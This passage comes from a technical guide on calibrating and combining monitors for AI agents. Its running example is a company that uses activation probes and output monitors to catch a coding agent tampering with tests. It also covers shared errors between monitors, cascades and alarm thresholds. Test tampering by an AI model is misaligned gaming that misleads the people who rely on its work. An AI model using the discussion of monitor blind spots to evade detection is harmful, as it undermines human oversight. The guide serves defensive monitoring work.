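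If the company corrects the probe's probabilities to 16.7% and 0.1%, the probe's Brier score is 0.0043, compared with 0.0050 for a constant prediction of 0.5%. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, relies mainly on the Brier score and a similar measure so that a constant prediction doesn't look strong. But when the target is rare, every sensible monitor has a Brier score near zero, so the company has to compare its probe with the constant prediction. The probe's score is 13% lower.

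The ECE can also be low despite large errors in the scores that matter most, if those scores are rare. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 tasks score 0.9 but only 50 of those involve tampering, and the other scores are perfectly calibrated. The 500 scores are too high by 0.8, but they cover only 0.5% of tasks, so the ECE is 0.004. Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin and would be 0.8 here.

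The choice of bins also affects the measured calibration error. Suppose 100 tasks score 0.62 and 72 of them involve tampering, while another 100 score 0.78 and 68 of them involve tampering. A bin that holds all 200 has an average score of 0.70 and a tampering rate of 70%, so the measured error is zero even though every score is wrong by 0.10. Kumar and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, binning never overstates the calibration error. In an experiment with an image classifier, the measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

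With limited data, finer bins instead overstate calibration error, because chance alone produces gaps between predicted and observed rates in small bins. If 100 cases are spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated signal will have a measured ECE of about 0.10.

Standard bins work poorly for the company's scores. Ten bins of equal width would put nearly all its tasks in the lowest bin, while ten bins with equal numbers of tasks would mix the few high scores with thousands of low ones. The company would do better to set the boundaries by hand, for example at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2, and to label extra tasks from the upper bins.

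### Fitting a calibration map

Raw probe scores are often too extreme. Guo and colleagues explain that this happens in neural networks because training can still reduce the loss by making the model more confident, even after it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly. The same can happen to a probe with thousands of weights and only hundreds of training examples. To correct the scores, a developer fits a calibration map, a function that turns each raw score into a probability. The labelled cases for this fit must be separate from the probe's training data, on which its scores look better than they are. The developer needs a third set of cases to test the result.

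Platt scaling, also called logistic scaling, works on z, the pooled score before the sigmoid σ. The calibrated probability is

q = σ(az + b).

The developer chooses a and b to minimise the log loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A value of a between 0 and 1 makes the scores less extreme, and b moves them all up or down. For z = 4, the raw probability is σ(4) = 0.98, but with a = 0.4 and b = −0.3 it becomes σ(0.4 × 4 − 0.3) = σ(1.3) = 0.79.

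Temperature scaling fits only one number, T, and computes q = σ(z/T). It can correct scores that are uniformly too extreme or too close to 0.5. However, it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot correct a probe that overestimates the probability of tampering at every score.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises, and fits the best step-shaped curve that meets this condition. For example, five tasks might have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means tampering. The second and third outcomes are in the wrong order, so the method averages them and assigns probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. This flexibility helps when the true curve has an odd shape, but here the method assigns a probability of 1 to scores of 0.7 and above on the evidence of two tasks.

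With few labels, Platt scaling is usually a safer choice than binning, which replaces each score with the share of true cases in its bin. Kumar and colleagues show that a method with a small, fixed number of parameters, such as Platt scaling, needs cases in proportion to 1/ε² to come within an error ε of the best curve of its type, so halving the error takes four times as many. Binning takes about B/ε² cases for B bins. Kumar and colleagues also propose fitting a simple curve first and then averaging its values within bins, which takes far fewer labels than plain binning and still lets the developer measure the remaining error.

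Platt scaling can work better than isotonic regression when the calibration set is small. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on four open language models to predict whether an answer to a medical question is correct, and fitted calibration maps on about 100 cases each. Platt scaling cut the average ECE from 0.341 to 0.135, while isotonic regression cut it only to 0.234. *NEXUS* (2026), which presents a safety monitor for tool-using agents, also favors Platt scaling because isotonic regression may overfit a small calibration set.

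When the target is rare, the main constraint is the number of true cases. A random sample of 1,000 of the company's tasks would contain about five with tampering, which is too few to fit any of these curves well.

A strictly increasing map g leaves AUROC unchanged because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and g(s₁) > g(s₀) exactly when s₁ > s₀. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and Platt scaling is if a is positive. A negative a would reverse the ranking, which should prompt the developer to re-examine the probe. Isotonic regression can change AUROC because its flat steps create ties. In the example with five tasks, it raises AUROC from 0.83 to 0.92 by turning one wrong comparison into a tie, but on new tasks the ties could just as easily lower it.

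In *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026), an audit of models that predict cancer survival, Platt scaling improved calibration on real data and left the ranking measure unchanged. Isotonic regression failed in four of five rounds of cross-validation for each model.

These maps use only the score, so they cannot repair a probe that ranks cases wrongly. One of Mishra and colleagues' probes gave a wrong answer to a statistics question a 1.000 probability of being correct and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme but still favor the wrong answer. A map also cannot remove a confounder or correct the labels. Using labels from the reviewer who wrongly marks 1% of clean tasks as tampered, the company would calibrate its unflagged tasks to a 1.1% probability of tampering, about ten times the true rate.

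### Correcting for a changed base rate

Because tampering is rare, the company will probably fit its map from scores to probabilities on a dataset where tampering is much more common than in its traffic. The resulting probabilities are right for that dataset and much too high for the traffic, but the company can correct them.

Let f₁(s) be the frequency of score s among true cases, f₀(s) its frequency among clean ones, and π the base rate in the calibration set. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case with score s is a true one are

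P(Y = 1 | s)/P(Y = 0 | s) = [f₁(s)/f₀(s)] × [π/(1 − π)].

Only the last factor depends on the base rate. If the traffic has a base rate of π′, the company therefore replaces that factor:

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

In a balanced set, the prior odds π/(1 − π) are 1, and a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. At a base rate of 0.5%, the odds become 9 × 0.005/0.995 = 0.0452, so the probability is 0.0452/1.0452, or about 4.3%.

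| Score calibrated on a balanced set | Probability at a 0.5% base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 4.3% |
| 0.99 | 33% |
| 0.995 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 83% |

For a Platt map, the correction subtracts ln 199, or about 5.29, from b and leaves a unchanged, so the ranking stays the same. The company needs a good estimate of the base rate, because if it were 1% instead of 0.5%, a score of 0.9 would correspond to a probability of 8.3%.

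The derivation assumes that f₁ and f₀ are the same in both populations, meaning that true cases receive the same mix of scores in the traffic as in the calibration set, and so do clean cases. Statisticians call a change that meets this condition label shift. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) treats label shift as one possible explanation for miscalibration that an analyst should test, and the company should test it too.

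The assumption fails if the clean calibration tasks are unusually easy, as they are when a developer discards ambiguous cases. Suppose the company left out legitimate test edits, so clean tasks in the traffic are three times as likely to score 0.9 as those in the calibration set. The odds before the base-rate correction then fall from 9:1 to 3:1, and the true probability is 1.5% instead of 4.3%.

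The company can partly check the assumption without labels. At a base rate of 0.5%, it expects its probe to flag 2,390 tasks a week. If the probe flags 5,000, either tampering has become more common or the mix of scores has changed, and the company needs new labels to tell which.

### How well calibrated are monitoring probes?

In their study of high-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues plotted reliability curves for their three best probe designs on each evaluation data set. Calibration varied between data sets and was particularly poor on Mental Health and on MTS, a collection of medical dialogues. The MTS test set has only 86 conversations, so its curve is probably mostly noise. Mental Health has 540, and the probes also ranked its conversations worse than nearly all the language-model monitors did. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes had not robustly learned what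 "high-stakes" means in those conversations. A calibration map would not fix that problem. Most of the language-model monitors were poorly calibrated too.

The curves lie mostly above the diagonal, so the probes underestimated the stakes relative to GPT-4o's labels. A correction fitted to these labels would estimate how likely GPT-4o is to call a conversation high-stakes. That seems a reasonable stand-in for human judgment, since human annotators agreed with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time and with one another 77.6%. In a summary of the study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues consider the underestimates acceptable for filtering but say decisions affecting users would require a correction.

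Scores that are too low on a test set could be too high on real traffic. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets. Suppose half the conversations that score 0.3 in such a set are high-stakes, so the score is too low. If only 5% of real conversations are high-stakes, correcting for the base rate lowers that half to 5%, and 0.3 is six times too high. Even this correction is unreliable, because they also removed ambiguous conversations from the test sets.

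Poor calibration also affected how McKenzie and colleagues combined monitors. They wanted a language model to re-examine the conversations that the probe classified with the least certainty. Because they couldn't rely on 0.5 as the point of greatest uncertainty, they chose the conversations closest to the median score. This works on balanced data, where the median falls between the two classes, but in the coding company's traffic the median task would almost certainly be clean. McKenzie and colleagues say they wouldn't recommend this selection method in deployment.

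Newer results range from excellent to very poor. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports an ECE of at most 0.010 for two probes on four kinds of text, in what it calls a small-scale analysis. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a probe that predicts whether a language model's forecast will prove correct. The probe and the model's stated confidence ranked forecasts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. When the model stated 93% confidence, its forecasts were correct 70% of the time. However, the probe's ECE rose to 0.140 on questions from one unfamiliar news source.

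Mishra and colleagues found the worst calibration. Across four models and four writing styles, the raw expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.19 to 0.40. After Platt scaling, only one of the 16 combinations fell below 0.05. Each combination had about 100 cases, and with that few, even a perfectly calibrated probe could show an ECE near 0.10 by chance. The corrected probes may therefore be better calibrated than they appear, but the raw errors are too large to be due to chance alone.

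Monitors that answer only yes or no have no score to calibrate. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) addresses this by training a linear probe on the judging model's activations to predict whether its verdict is correct. On tasks with objectively correct answers, the probe gave better results than all the alternatives tested. The method requires access to the judge's activations.

A calibration map thatworked well can also fail when the inputs change. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 16 image models and tested them on satellite and aerial pictures. On two data sets, models pretrained on such imagery had an average ECE of about 0.02 with clear pictures and 0.44 under heavy simulated cloud. Temperature scaling did not prevent the increase. Language models may respond differently, but their calibration maps also depend on the data developers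 fit them on.

### Calibration within groups

A score can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated within every group of tasks. Suppose half the company's tasks are in Python and half in TypeScript, and 400 of the 500 cases of tampering happen in Python. The probe has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 2% in both languages.

| | Python | TypeScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
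| Flagged and tampered | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Flagged and clean | 992 | 998 | 1,990 |
| Share of flagged tasks that involve tampering | 24.4% | 7.4% | 16.7% |

If the company gives every flagged task a probability of 16.7%, its scores are calibrated overall, because 400 of the 2,390 involve tampering. But it will expect 220 cases of tampering among the flagged Python tasks, where there are 320, and 180 among the flagged TypeScript tasks, where there are 80. The two errors of 100 cancel, so a reliability curve for all tasks would not reveal them.

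Only the base rate of tampering differs between the two languages, at 0.8% in Python and 0.2% in TypeScript, so the company can correct for it separately in each. On a balanced set, the odds that a flagged task involves tampering are 40 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 0.008/0.992 and converting the result to a probability gives 24.4% for Python. The same calculation with 0.002/0.998 gives 7.4% for TypeScript.

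The correction doesn't help if scores behave differently between groups. Mishra and colleagues rewrote the same medical questions and answers in several styles and, for each style, found the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. For Llama-3-8B, the best cutoff was 0.64 in textbook prose, 0.97 in a patient's wording, 1.00 in clinical notes and 0.04 in colloquial language. They chose each cutoff on only 200 cases, so some of the variation is noise. Differences in base rates cannot explain the variation, because each style had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A probe like this needs a different calibration map for each style.

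Separate maps require more labels. Suppose the company labels a random sample of its flagged tasks to estimate the probability of tampering for each language. It can use one pooled estimate for both languages or estimate each separately. The table gives the typical error of each approach, in percentage points.

| Flagged tasks labelled | Python, pooled | Python, separate | TypeScript, pooled | TypeScript, separate |
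|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| 40 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| 200 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 3 |

With ten labels, neither approach is very useful. The separate estimate for TypeScript has the smaller error, but it would be based on four or five tasks. There is about a 70% chance that none of those tasks involves tampering, and the company would then estimate the probability at zero. With 40 labels, separate estimates are already better for both languages. More labels barely improve the pooled estimate, because most of its error comes from treating two different groups as one.

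The break-even point depends on how much the groups differ. If the true figures were 18% and 15%, with equal numbers of flagged tasks in each language, the company would need about 600 labels before separate estimates did better. These numbers are also for estimating a single probability. Fitting a whole Platt map for TypeScript would require true cases across a range of scores, and 1,000 random TypeScript tasks contain only about two.

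A compromise is to fit one slope a for all tasks and a separate intercept b for each language. This is exactly right if a Platt map fits the pooled data at a common base rate and the languages differ only in how often tampering occurs. Python's b would then be 0.47 higher than the b for the average base rate, and TypeScript's would be 0.92 lower. The company could also pull each group's b towards the pooled value, strongly for groups with few labels and weakly for groups with many. If a group's reliability curve still has the wrong slope, the group needs its own a.

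The company could also use labels from its own traffic to retrain the probe. McKenzie and colleagues raised their probe's average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94 by adding 32 labelled examples from the target data to its training, and to more than 0.97 with 256. A Platt map could not have produced that improvement. But the company can't use the same labels for both retraining and calibration. Because retraining changes the scores, the company should retrain the probe first and then fit the map on separate labels.

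Calibration within each group doesn't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate at a given threshold, so that rate has to be calculated separately. The overall false-alarm rate is an average across groups, and as Gao notes, limiting it doesn't limit the rate in the worst-affected group.

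## Combining activation and output signals

Suppose the software company adds an output monitor that, like its probe, flags 80% of tampered tasks and 2% of clean ones. The company could use the probe to select which tasks the output monitor reads, raise an alarm when either or both fire, or fit a model that turns the two scores into one probability. In each case the result depends on how often the two monitors make the same mistakes, which their separate error rates don't show.

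### Cascades, joint rules and fitted models

In a cascade, a monitor that needs little compute checks every task and passes the suspicious ones to a monitor that needs more. McKenzie and colleagues recommend probes for the first stage, and Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade of this kind for Gemini. The company's probe would pass on 2,390 of the week's 100,000 tasks, which cuts the number the output monitor has to check by almost 98%. But the 100 tampered tasks that the probe missed would never reach the output monitor, so the cascade could catch at most 80% of the tampering. To raise that limit, the company would have to lower the probe's threshold, which would send more tasks to the output monitor.

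In this cascade, the probe only has to rank tasks, but the output monitor needs to be calibrated on the tasks that the probe forwards. About 16.7% of those tasks involve tampering, compared with 0.5% of all tasks, and the rest are clean tasks that the probe wrongly scored as suspicious. If the output monitor also flags half of these clean tasks, its false-alarm rate within the cascade is 50%, even though it is 2% on ordinary traffic.

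A joint rule can require both monitors to fire before it raises an alarm, or only one. If each stage of a cascade outputs only yes or no, the cascade raises exactly the same alarms as the rule that requires both, but uses less computation. The table shows how shared errors affect each rule over a week.

| Rule | Tampering caught, independent misses | Tampering caught, identical misses | False alarms, independent | False alarms, coinciding in 1% of clean tasks |
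|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must fire | 320 | 400 | 40 | 995 |
| Either may fire | 480 | 400 | 3,940 | 2,985 |

A rule that raises an alert only when both monitors flag a task still produces the false alarms they share, and a rule that needs only one flag still misses the tasks that both monitors miss. The company therefore has to measure the false-alarm and miss rates of the combined rule on labelled tasks, with both thresholds set as they will be in use.

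A fitted model can make finer distinctions, such as weighing a very high probe score against a mildly reassuring output score. The usual choice is logistic regression:

log-odds of tampering = b + a₁z₁ + a₂z₂,

where z₁ and z₂ are the two scores and the company estimates b, a₁ and a₂ from labelled tasks. The scores need not share a scale or be calibrated, but the final probability must be. Calibrating each score separately isn't enough, because adding up evidence from two monitors that respond to the same clue counts the clue twice.

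As with a calibration map, the company has to fit this model on tasks outside the probe's training data. The probe might appear to make no mistakes on its training tasks, and the fitted model would then give the output monitor almost no weight.

If labels are too scarce for a separate set, the company can use cross-fitting. It divides the labelled tasks into five parts, trains a probe on four and uses it to score the fifth, then repeats this until every task has been scored by a probe that didn't train on it. The company then fits the combination on those scores. Tasks from the same code repository should stay in the same part, because otherwise a probe can recognise a near-copy of a task it trained on.

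An alternative is to weight the signals equally, which requires no labels of misconduct. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) looked for runs in which a customer-service agent left its task unfinished without raising an error. They combined three signals: how far the agent's activations were from those in successful runs, how far its text was from the text of those runs, and whether a tool had returned an error. They put the signals on a common scale using only successful runs, then added them. The sum had an AUROC of 0.859, and tuning the weights with failure labels raised it only to 0.862.

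Naagarajan and Streif expect a lower figure, 0.813, in deployment. They got it by leaving each successful run out of the reference used to score that run. Activations alone reached 0.787 (95% interval 0.708 to 0.857), so the gain from combining the signals is small compared with the uncertainty.

Any weights given to the two signals can also go out of date. When an open model replaced GPT-4o in the role of the customer, the text signal's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the activation signal's rose from 0.781 to 0.810. A combined model fitted to the original conversations would have given the text signal far too much weight in the new ones.

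### What activations can add

A language model computes its activations from its input, so they hold no information beyond the complete input and the model's weights. If x is everything the model has read, including its own earlier words, W is its weights, h is its activations and Y is the target, then

I(Y; h | x, W) = 0.

An ideal reader with the input x and the agent's weights W could recompute the activations h, so it would gain nothing from a probe. A real output monitor usually lacks the weights and couldn't simulate the agent even if it had them. It may also miss one decisive line in a 10,000-token transcript. If the agent has computed information relevant to the target, a probe may extract it from the activations with less compute or more accurately than a second model could infer it from the text.

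Output confidence, the probability that a model assigns to its own words, is a much narrower signal than the full text. The model computes it from its last layer of activations, and this computation can lose information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which probes found information in the activations that was missing from the model's next-word predictions. How much of that information helps to detect misconduct is a separate question. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether there are dangerous states that only a monitor with access to activations could detect.

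### Tests against output confidence

Several 2026 studies tested whether probes improve on output confidence, mostly for predicting whether an answer is correct. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that confidence ranked answers better than a probe did in six of seven models with more than 410 million parameters. On Pythia-6.9B, the probe's AUROC was 0.157 lower. The probe's advantage was that it gives a score before the model has written anything. Comparing two signals doesn't show whether combining them would work better than using either alone.

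Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured the overlap directly, using probes that predicted a model's error in guessing each next word of Wikipedia text. Carmichael ranked the words by probe score and by the model's error, removed the part of each ranking that the model's confidence and the size of its activation vector could predict, and correlated what remained. In GPT-2, a small model, controlling for these two factors reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, the same control removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, and between 44% and 76% in individual models.

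The remainder also varied by model. It was substantial in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but close to the level of a random probe in the 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions. A company that finds a useful remainder in one agent therefore has to measure it again after changing models.

How much a probe adds also depends on what it is predicting. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe outperformed simple features of the prompt by at most about three percentage points when predicting whether answers were correct, but by 7.4 points when predicting whether the model would refuse or make up an answer. The paper's explanation is that the model has to compute its own decision to refuse, whereas correctness depends on the outside world. By that reasoning, a probe should add more when predicting whether the coding agent will delete a test than whether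 its code contains a bug. However, the text features came from simple classifiers, and a capable output monitor might close much of the gap.

Calibration can change which signal looks better. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the raw scores of a non-linear probe had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the signals compared. After Platt scaling, the output-based signals generally had lower ECEs than the probes, although a linear probe still had the best Brier score. Part of the probes' initial advantage therefore came from poor scaling of the output signals.

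Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, tested a combination of activation and output signals. They wrote 155 sets of four physics problems that differ only in one detail, and used a computer algebra system to prove that this detail cannot affect the answer. For example, one set asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and gives the laboratory's floor area as 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². Qwen2.5-7B answered 36 J every time, but became less confident in that answer as the stated area increased. A set counted as "sensitive" if changing the detail cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of at least 1.65.

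The study compared ways to predict sensitivity on 135 of the sets, 70 of which were sensitive. One predictor used only entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words. Another used nine measurements, including entropy and the length of the prompt.

| Predictor | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted entropy | 0.727 | 0.091 | 0.214 |
| Nine measurements without activations | 0.705 | 0.106 | 0.229 |
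| Probe on activations | 0.760 | 0.104 | 0.204 |
| Nine measurements plus activations | 0.772 | 0.171 | 0.224 |

Adding activations to the nine measurements gave the best ranking and the worst calibration. AUROC rose by 0.067, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0.137, so the improvement could be zero. The probe's lead of 0.033 over entropy is even less certain. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar calculated these intervals by repeatedly resampling the sets and scoring both predictors on the same resample, which removes variation caused by some samples being harder than others. They recommend this comparison with a fitted signal that takes little compute as the standard test of a probe. Against a word-counting classifier, the same probe would have appeared to lead by 0.11.

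The calibration result is clearer. With 135 cases spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated predictor would show an ECE of about 0.09 by chance. The entropy predictor's 0.091 is no evidence of miscalibration, but the combination's 0.171 is nearly twice the chance level. Overfitting is a likely cause, since each activation vector has 3,584 entries and the training data had only 135 sets. A calibration map fitted to further cases might correct the probabilities. Until then, the combination is reasonable for ordering cases for review but poor for deciding whether a particular case is worth reviewing.

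### Gains that come from the fitting

Even a reliable improvement doesn't show that a probe has found information missing from the output. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example. An output O is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. The model is right with probability 0.73 when O is −1 or 1, and 0.50 when O is 0. The prediction from logistic regression on O can only rise, fall or stay flat as O increases, so its best fit predicts the same probability for all three values. Adding O² as a second input makes the predictions exactly right, even though O² contains no information that isn't already in O. A company that only wants better alarms can accept such a gain from a probe, but a more flexible model of the output could have produced the same gain without reading any activations.

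Liang and colleagues then checked how often comparisons of this kind show a gain when none exists. They used image classifiers and "routing" signals, which record how much different parts of a network contribute to an answer. They kept the real outputs and routing signals but replaced the labels, marking each answer correct or incorrect at random with a probability that depended only on the classifier's confidence. The routing signals therefore could not add any information about the labels. Yet in 308 of 600 tests, a small neural network seemed to predict the labels better when it also received the routing signals. Linear probes never showed a false gain.

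The cause was the rule for ending training, which kept the version of each network with the best accuracy on validation data, while the researchers scored the networks by log loss. Accuracy ignores how confident a prediction is, so the rule picked too early a version of the network that received only confidence. On average, it picked the version after 18 passes through the data, while log loss would have picked the one after 56. The rule affected the network with routing signals much less, picking the version after 37 passes instead of 42, so that network scored better and the routing signals seemed to add information. When the researchers used log loss to pick versions from the same training runs, false gains fell from 50 in 120 tests to none. Replacing the routing signals with pure noise had also produced false gains, in 80 of 120 tests, and these disappeared too.

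The corrected comparison turned out to be too insensitive. Liang and colleagues planted a weak but real signal and ran 20 trials in each of two settings. The corrected comparison never detected the signal, while a conditional permutation test detected it in 11 trials in one setting and 10 in the other. The permutation test reassigns the routing signals among cases, favouring assignments that are plausible given each case's output, and refits the probe each time. The signal counts as informative if the probe performs better with the real assignment than with nearly all of 79 reassignments. The test depends on a good estimate of which assignments are plausible. With the real labels, it found evidence of extra information in 12 of 176 combinations of model family, probe and output measure, but none of those 12 passed a stricter comparison with noise.

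These rates apply to image classifiers, but the coding company can run the same check on its own procedure. For each labelled task, it would draw a new label at random using the output monitor's calibrated probability, then fit the combined model to the new labels with and without the probe. If it repeats this 100 times and the probe appears to improve the model in more than a handful of runs, the fitting procedure is producing false improvements. The company should also plant a weak signal to check that the procedure can detect it.

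### What agreement proves

A flag from either monitor multiplies the odds of tampering by 0.80/0.02 = 40, which raises the probability from 0.5% to 16.7%. If both monitors flag a task and their errors are independent, the second flag multiplies the odds by another 40 and the probability rises to 89%. In 100,000 tasks, both would flag 320 tampered tasks and about 40 clean ones. If their false alarms instead coincide in 1% of clean tasks, both would flag 995 clean tasks, and the probability would be only 24%.

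Independence here means independence within each class. Among clean tasks, a false alarm from one monitor must not make a false alarm from the other more likely, and the same applies to misses among tampered tasks. Two good monitors will still agree more often than chance across all tasks, because both respond to tampering.

Language models used as judges often make errors that are far from independent. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) took a set of factual claims, altered a number or a name in some of them, and asked three small models from different companies whether each claim was true. The correlation between the judges' mistakes on altered claims was 0.402 for numbers and 0.368 for names. Among claims whose alteration GPT-4o could detect, the three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of those with a false number, 3.13 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. For names,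 the rate was only 3.1%, but that was 18.13 times the expected rate. The ratio can be misleading without the rate, because in a third group of claims a single unanimous error out of 296 produced a ratio of 54.55.

A cascade that escalates only disagreements cannot catch unanimous errors. When claims were altered to include false numbers, the majority of the panel accepted 42.7% of them. Checking disagreements against a trusted reference text reduced this to 20.1%, and checking every claim the majority had accepted reduced it to zero. Using larger judges did not help. A panel of models with 27 to 72 billion parameters unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims, compared with 10 for the small panel. Giving the small panel the relevant evidence eliminated its unanimous errors, although the judges' remaining mistakes were still correlated. The coding company could get equivalent evidence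 by rerunning the original tests.

A probe and an output monitor can share errors for several reasons.

- **Labels.** If the company trained the probe on the output monitor's verdicts, the probe has learned to reproduce the monitor's mistakes. Two monitors trained on labels from the same third model have the same problem.
- **Evidence.** An agent's false claim that a test was obsolete is part of the text that the output monitor reads, and it also affects the agent's later activations.
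- **Confounders.** Both monitors may respond to repeated test failures, or to any edit of a test file.
- **Difficulty.** Some cases are hard for everyone. Slides published by EACL, a computational-linguistics conference, note that differences in difficulty are enough to violate independence, even among annotators who work separately.

The company can easily measure shared false alarms, because clean tasks are plentiful. In 1,000 tasks known to be clean, it should expect ten shared false alarms if 1% of clean tasks trigger both monitors, and fewer than one if the monitors' false alarms are independent. To measure shared misses, the company needs known cases of tampering. Out of 50 such cases, about two would escape both monitors if their misses were independent, and ten would if their misses were identical.

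### Estimating error rates without ground truth

Medical statisticians developed latent-class methods to estimate the error rates of diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. These methods treat the true state of each case as unknown and infer it from the pattern of agreement between tests. *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different disease rates, and if the tests' errors are independent both among people who have the disease and among those who don't.

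The method works because two populations supply as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Two monitors sort tasks into four groups (both fire, only the first fires, only the second fires, neither fires). The four shares add up to one, so a single population supplies three independent numbers. The five unknowns are the base rate and each monitor's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. If the monitors' error rates are the same in both populations, the second supplies three more numbers and adds only its own base rate to the unknowns, for a total of six numbers and six unknowns.

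The company could use its Python tasks, where the base rate is 0.8%, and its TypeScript tasks, where it is 0.2%. To keep the algebra short, suppose it knows that both monitors have the same sensitivity a and the same false-alarm rate f. With θ for the base rate, m for the share of tasks that each monitor flags and j for the share that both flag,

m = θa + (1 − θ)f and j = θa² + (1 − θ)f².

Eliminating θ gives

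j = (a + f)m − af.

The two languages give two points on this line. Its slope is a + f, and its intercept gives af. The counts for a week, out of 50,000 tasks in each language, would be as follows.

| | Python | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that each monitor flags | 1,312 | 1,078 |
| Tasks that both flag, errors independent | 276 | 84 |
| Tasks that both flag, false alarms coinciding in 1% of clean tasks | 752 | 563 |

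With independent errors, the slope is (276 − 84)/(1,312 − 1,078) = 0.82 and af is 0.016. Solving gives a = 0.80 and f = 0.02, which are the correct values, and the company obtains them without labelling any tasks.

If the false alarms coincide, the same calculation gives a = 0.80 and f = 0.0077, which is less than half the true false-alarm rate. The company would estimate 1,170 tampered tasks in Python and 875 in TypeScript, when the true numbers are 400 and 100, because the method counts most of the shared false alarms as tampering. The company couldn't detect the error from the data, because six unknowns can fit six numbers exactly. In the extreme case where the output monitor is a copy of the probe, j equals m, and the solution is a = 1 and f = 0, the values for a perfect monitor.

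*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) had already described a method for several observers, such as clinicians who record the same patient's history. According to the documentation of Stan, a statistical programming language, the model also works for diagnostic tests. The method starts with a guess at the true state of each case, such as the majority verdict, and uses these guesses to calculate each observer's error rates. It then uses the error rates to revise the probability of each state, giving more weight to observers who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. With three monitors, one population is enough, because the frequencies of the eight possible patterns of verdicts provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns.

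Adding a third monitor doesn't correct for shared errors. If an independent probe is added to two language models that make the same mistakes, the models' agreement outweighs the probe's results. The models then look more accurate than they are, and the probe looks less accurate than it is. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) is a thesis on the effects of such dependent errors.

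Fitting a latent-class model also doesn't establish what its classes represent. If both of the company's monitors respond to repeated test failures, the model may estimate the rate of those failures, which the company would mistake for the rate of tampering. Statisticians can add terms for dependence between the monitors, but with two monitors and two populations, the model then has more unknowns than the data can determine, so the company also needs labelled tasks.

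## Setting an alarm threshold from a limited sample

Whichever signal or combination the software company uses, it has to choose a threshold, the score above which a task goes to a reviewer. At fifteen minutes per review, a team of 15 people can handle 2,400 tasks a week. That is just enough for the 2,390 that the probe flags at a false-alarm rate of 2%, so the team could not keep up at a higher rate. But the company has to choose the threshold from a sample of clean tasks, and the false-alarm rate in later traffic may be higher than in that sample.

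### The alarm unit

The alarm unit is whatever a single alarm covers. For the company, it is a task, because a reviewer who receives an alarm reads the whole task, no matter how many of its steps scored too high. If an alarm suspended a customer's session instead, the unit would be the session.

Test results often give false alarms per row of a data set, and a row may be a single step. If a clean task has n steps and each raises a false alarm with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm is

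1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each step independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a clean task is 22.6% for five steps, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. If the company allowed false alarms on 2% of steps and its tasks had 50 steps each, it would flag 64% of clean tasks, or about 63,000 a week.

Steps in the same task are rarely independent, since they share most of their text. Gao points out that the false alarm rate per step then determines the rate per task only within wide limits. If the rate per step is p and each task has n steps, the rate per task can be as low as p, if false alarms occur on every step of a task or on none, or as high as np (capped at 100%), if no task has more than one.

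The company can avoid the problem by setting the threshold from whole tasks. When any step can raise the alarm, a task raises it exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold. The company can therefore record the highest score in each clean task and set the threshold from those scores, which already reflect any dependence between steps. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that use tools and shows that it works for any statistic computed as the task proceeds, such as a running average.

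The clean tasks in the sample need the same mix of lengths as the traffic. A threshold that gives 2% false alarms on tasks of 20 independent steps would give 4.9% on tasks of 50.

### A rule for small samples

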